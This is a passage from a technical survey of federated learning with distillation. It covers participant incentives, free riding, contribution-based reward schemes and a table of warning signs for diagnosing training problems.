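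**Label quality** has the weakest evidence. *FedSIR* (2026) gives participants with unreliable labels extra guidance from a shared model and lets those with clean labels train on their labels alone, but it doesn't measure how each participant's gain changes as its labels get worse. Fan and colleagues corrupted the labels of two participants but left those two out of the average.

### Why participants leave or contribute nothing

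The first participant in the four-way example has a reason to leave. If it leaves, the others lose their best teacher, and the second participant, which gained only three points, may no longer find the exchange worthwhile. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (Yi, Niu and Wei, 2025) treats joining as a game and finds that participants with data of similar quality join as a group.

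A participant may also leave before a gain arrives. Suppose it would reach 74% accuracy alone, and the shared model gives it 50, 62, 70, 76 and 77% in the first five rounds. The differences from 74% add up to −35 points. If accuracy stays at 77%, the participant needs another 12 rounds to make up the deficit. Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026), in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, tracked this running total for parameter averaging, including costs and payments. After 200 rounds of an existing scheme, between 79% and 100% of participants were still behind.

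One remedy is to let participants cut their contributions before their losses pass a set limit, but with low limits this made training collapse in 56 of 57 runs because everyone cut back before the shared model had learned anything useful. Meghrazi and colleagues instead suspend the limit for a period announced in advance. Each participant also trains a private final layer and uses it only if it does at least as well as the shared one on held-out data. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven classes, participants then matched or beat training alone 88% of the time after that period, compared with 14% under the original scheme. On similarly uneven MNIST data, they did so 43% of the time, because some participants already had perfect accuracy when training alone.

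Early losses matter less in FedMD, where participants finish training on their own before the exchange begins. A hospital can also keep using its old model until the new one is better, so the running total overstates its loss. The hospital still pays for the computing and accepts some risk to its patients' privacy.

A *free rider* takes the benefits without contributing. *How to Democratise and Protect AI* (2020) gives the example of a party with no data and no model that still receives the shared model. Free riding is also possible when parties exchange predictions. If three hospitals each give tuberculosis a probability of 80% and a free rider sends equal probabilities for three classes, the average falls to 68%, but the free rider still gets a useful training target. It would be harder to detect if it sent back the previous round's averages, which would be close to everyone else's predictions.

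Honest participants may also limit what they contribute. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020) points out that a large bank may not want to improve the models of smaller competitors. Participants may also send distorted updates because they want a shared model that suits their own data, a motive identified in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024).

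### Rules that reward contribution

One kind of rule rewards participants with more accurate models. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* proposes giving better models to participants who contribute more. In *Adaptive Dual-Mode Distillation with Incentive Schemes for Scalable, Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), which uses distillation, the server rewards participants with its own model's logits, adapted to the classes each participant has.

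*A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) measures fairness as the correlation between contribution and reward, and estimates contribution by the accuracy a participant reaches alone. If the reward is final accuracy, the correlation in the four-way example is 0.996, which is almost perfectly fair by this measure, even though the strongest participant lost accuracy. If the reward is the change in accuracy, the correlation is −0.995. It is hard to reward the strongest participant with accuracy, since it already has the best model. Kuttivelil and Obraczka allow one-way transfers, so that participant could teach without learning, but it would then need some other reward.

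One possibility is to pay participants. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) analyses participants who each want to reach a target accuracy as cheaply as possible. Without cooperation, their total costs can be far higher. The paper proposes a rule that calculates how much data each participant should supply and pays them exactly what that data cost, which removes the incentive to lie but requires someone to fund the payments.

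Any such rule has to measure contribution, often without labels. *Federated Inference* (2026) considers equal shares and shares based on confidence, but participants can easily fake confidence. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) rewards participants according to how their reports relate to one another. Under its scheme, telling the truth is the best strategy if the reports are categories and most participants are honest. An honest majority can still be ignorant, as in the example where eight of ten hospitals had never treated tuberculosis.

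A poorly designed measure can reward free riders as much as honest participants. In *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026), 30 participants trained a digit-reading network, and five of them sent zeros, random noise or old updates. To protect privacy, one version of the system revealed only whether each update's quality score passed a threshold. Late in training, random noise regularly passed and earned as much as honest updates. A version that based rewards on the score itself continued to penalise noise. This experiment used parameter updates, and the results could differ when participants exchange predictions instead.

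Contribution scores can also be unfair to honest participants. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that they may penalise participants merely because their data differ from the majority's. Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) add in *FedRandom* that the scores can change considerably with the method used to combine updates. A hospital with rare cases could therefore lose its reward because of the method chosen rather than because of its data.

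### Warning signs during training

A participant can catch many problems early by keeping a copy of its local-only model and comparing it with the distilled model on private validation data after every round. Experiments have produced several remedies. With mildly uneven data, Nguyen and colleagues got better results with a distillation weight of 0.25 to 0.5 than with larger weights. Sodhani and colleagues corrected excessive regularisation on ImageNet by cutting weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.00001 and then to zero. For translation, they gradually reduced label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct word to the others. Li and Wang found a remedy for temporary drops in accuracy.

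| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the participant's own data stays below the local-only model's | The peers' predictions conflict with its data | Lower the distillation weight, change partners or return to the local model |
| Training loss is higher and validation accuracy lower than when training alone | Too much regularisation | Reduce weight decay or label smoothing as training continues |
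| Accuracy drops, then recovers within a couple of rounds | Private and public training pull too hard in turn | Make fewer passes over private data and use larger public batches |
| Accuracy keeps falling from round to round | Repeated exchange is losing information | Keep the true labels in the loss and return to the best earlier model |
| Accuracy rises on everyone's data but falls on the participant's usual classes | The model is adapting to other participants' class frequencies | Retrain the final layer on private data or use separate heads |
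| The averaged predictions are often wrong on labelled examples | Many participants lack those classes | Weight peers by class or leave out predictions on unfamiliar inputs |
| Peers agree more, but accuracy doesn't rise | They are converging without learning anything useful | Try more relevant public inputs or different partners |
| One network falls to chance-level accuracy | A failing peer may drag the others down | Stop learning from it and lower its learning rate |
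| Adding peers brings no improvement | The new peers add little that the others lack | Stop adding similar peers and look for ones with different data |
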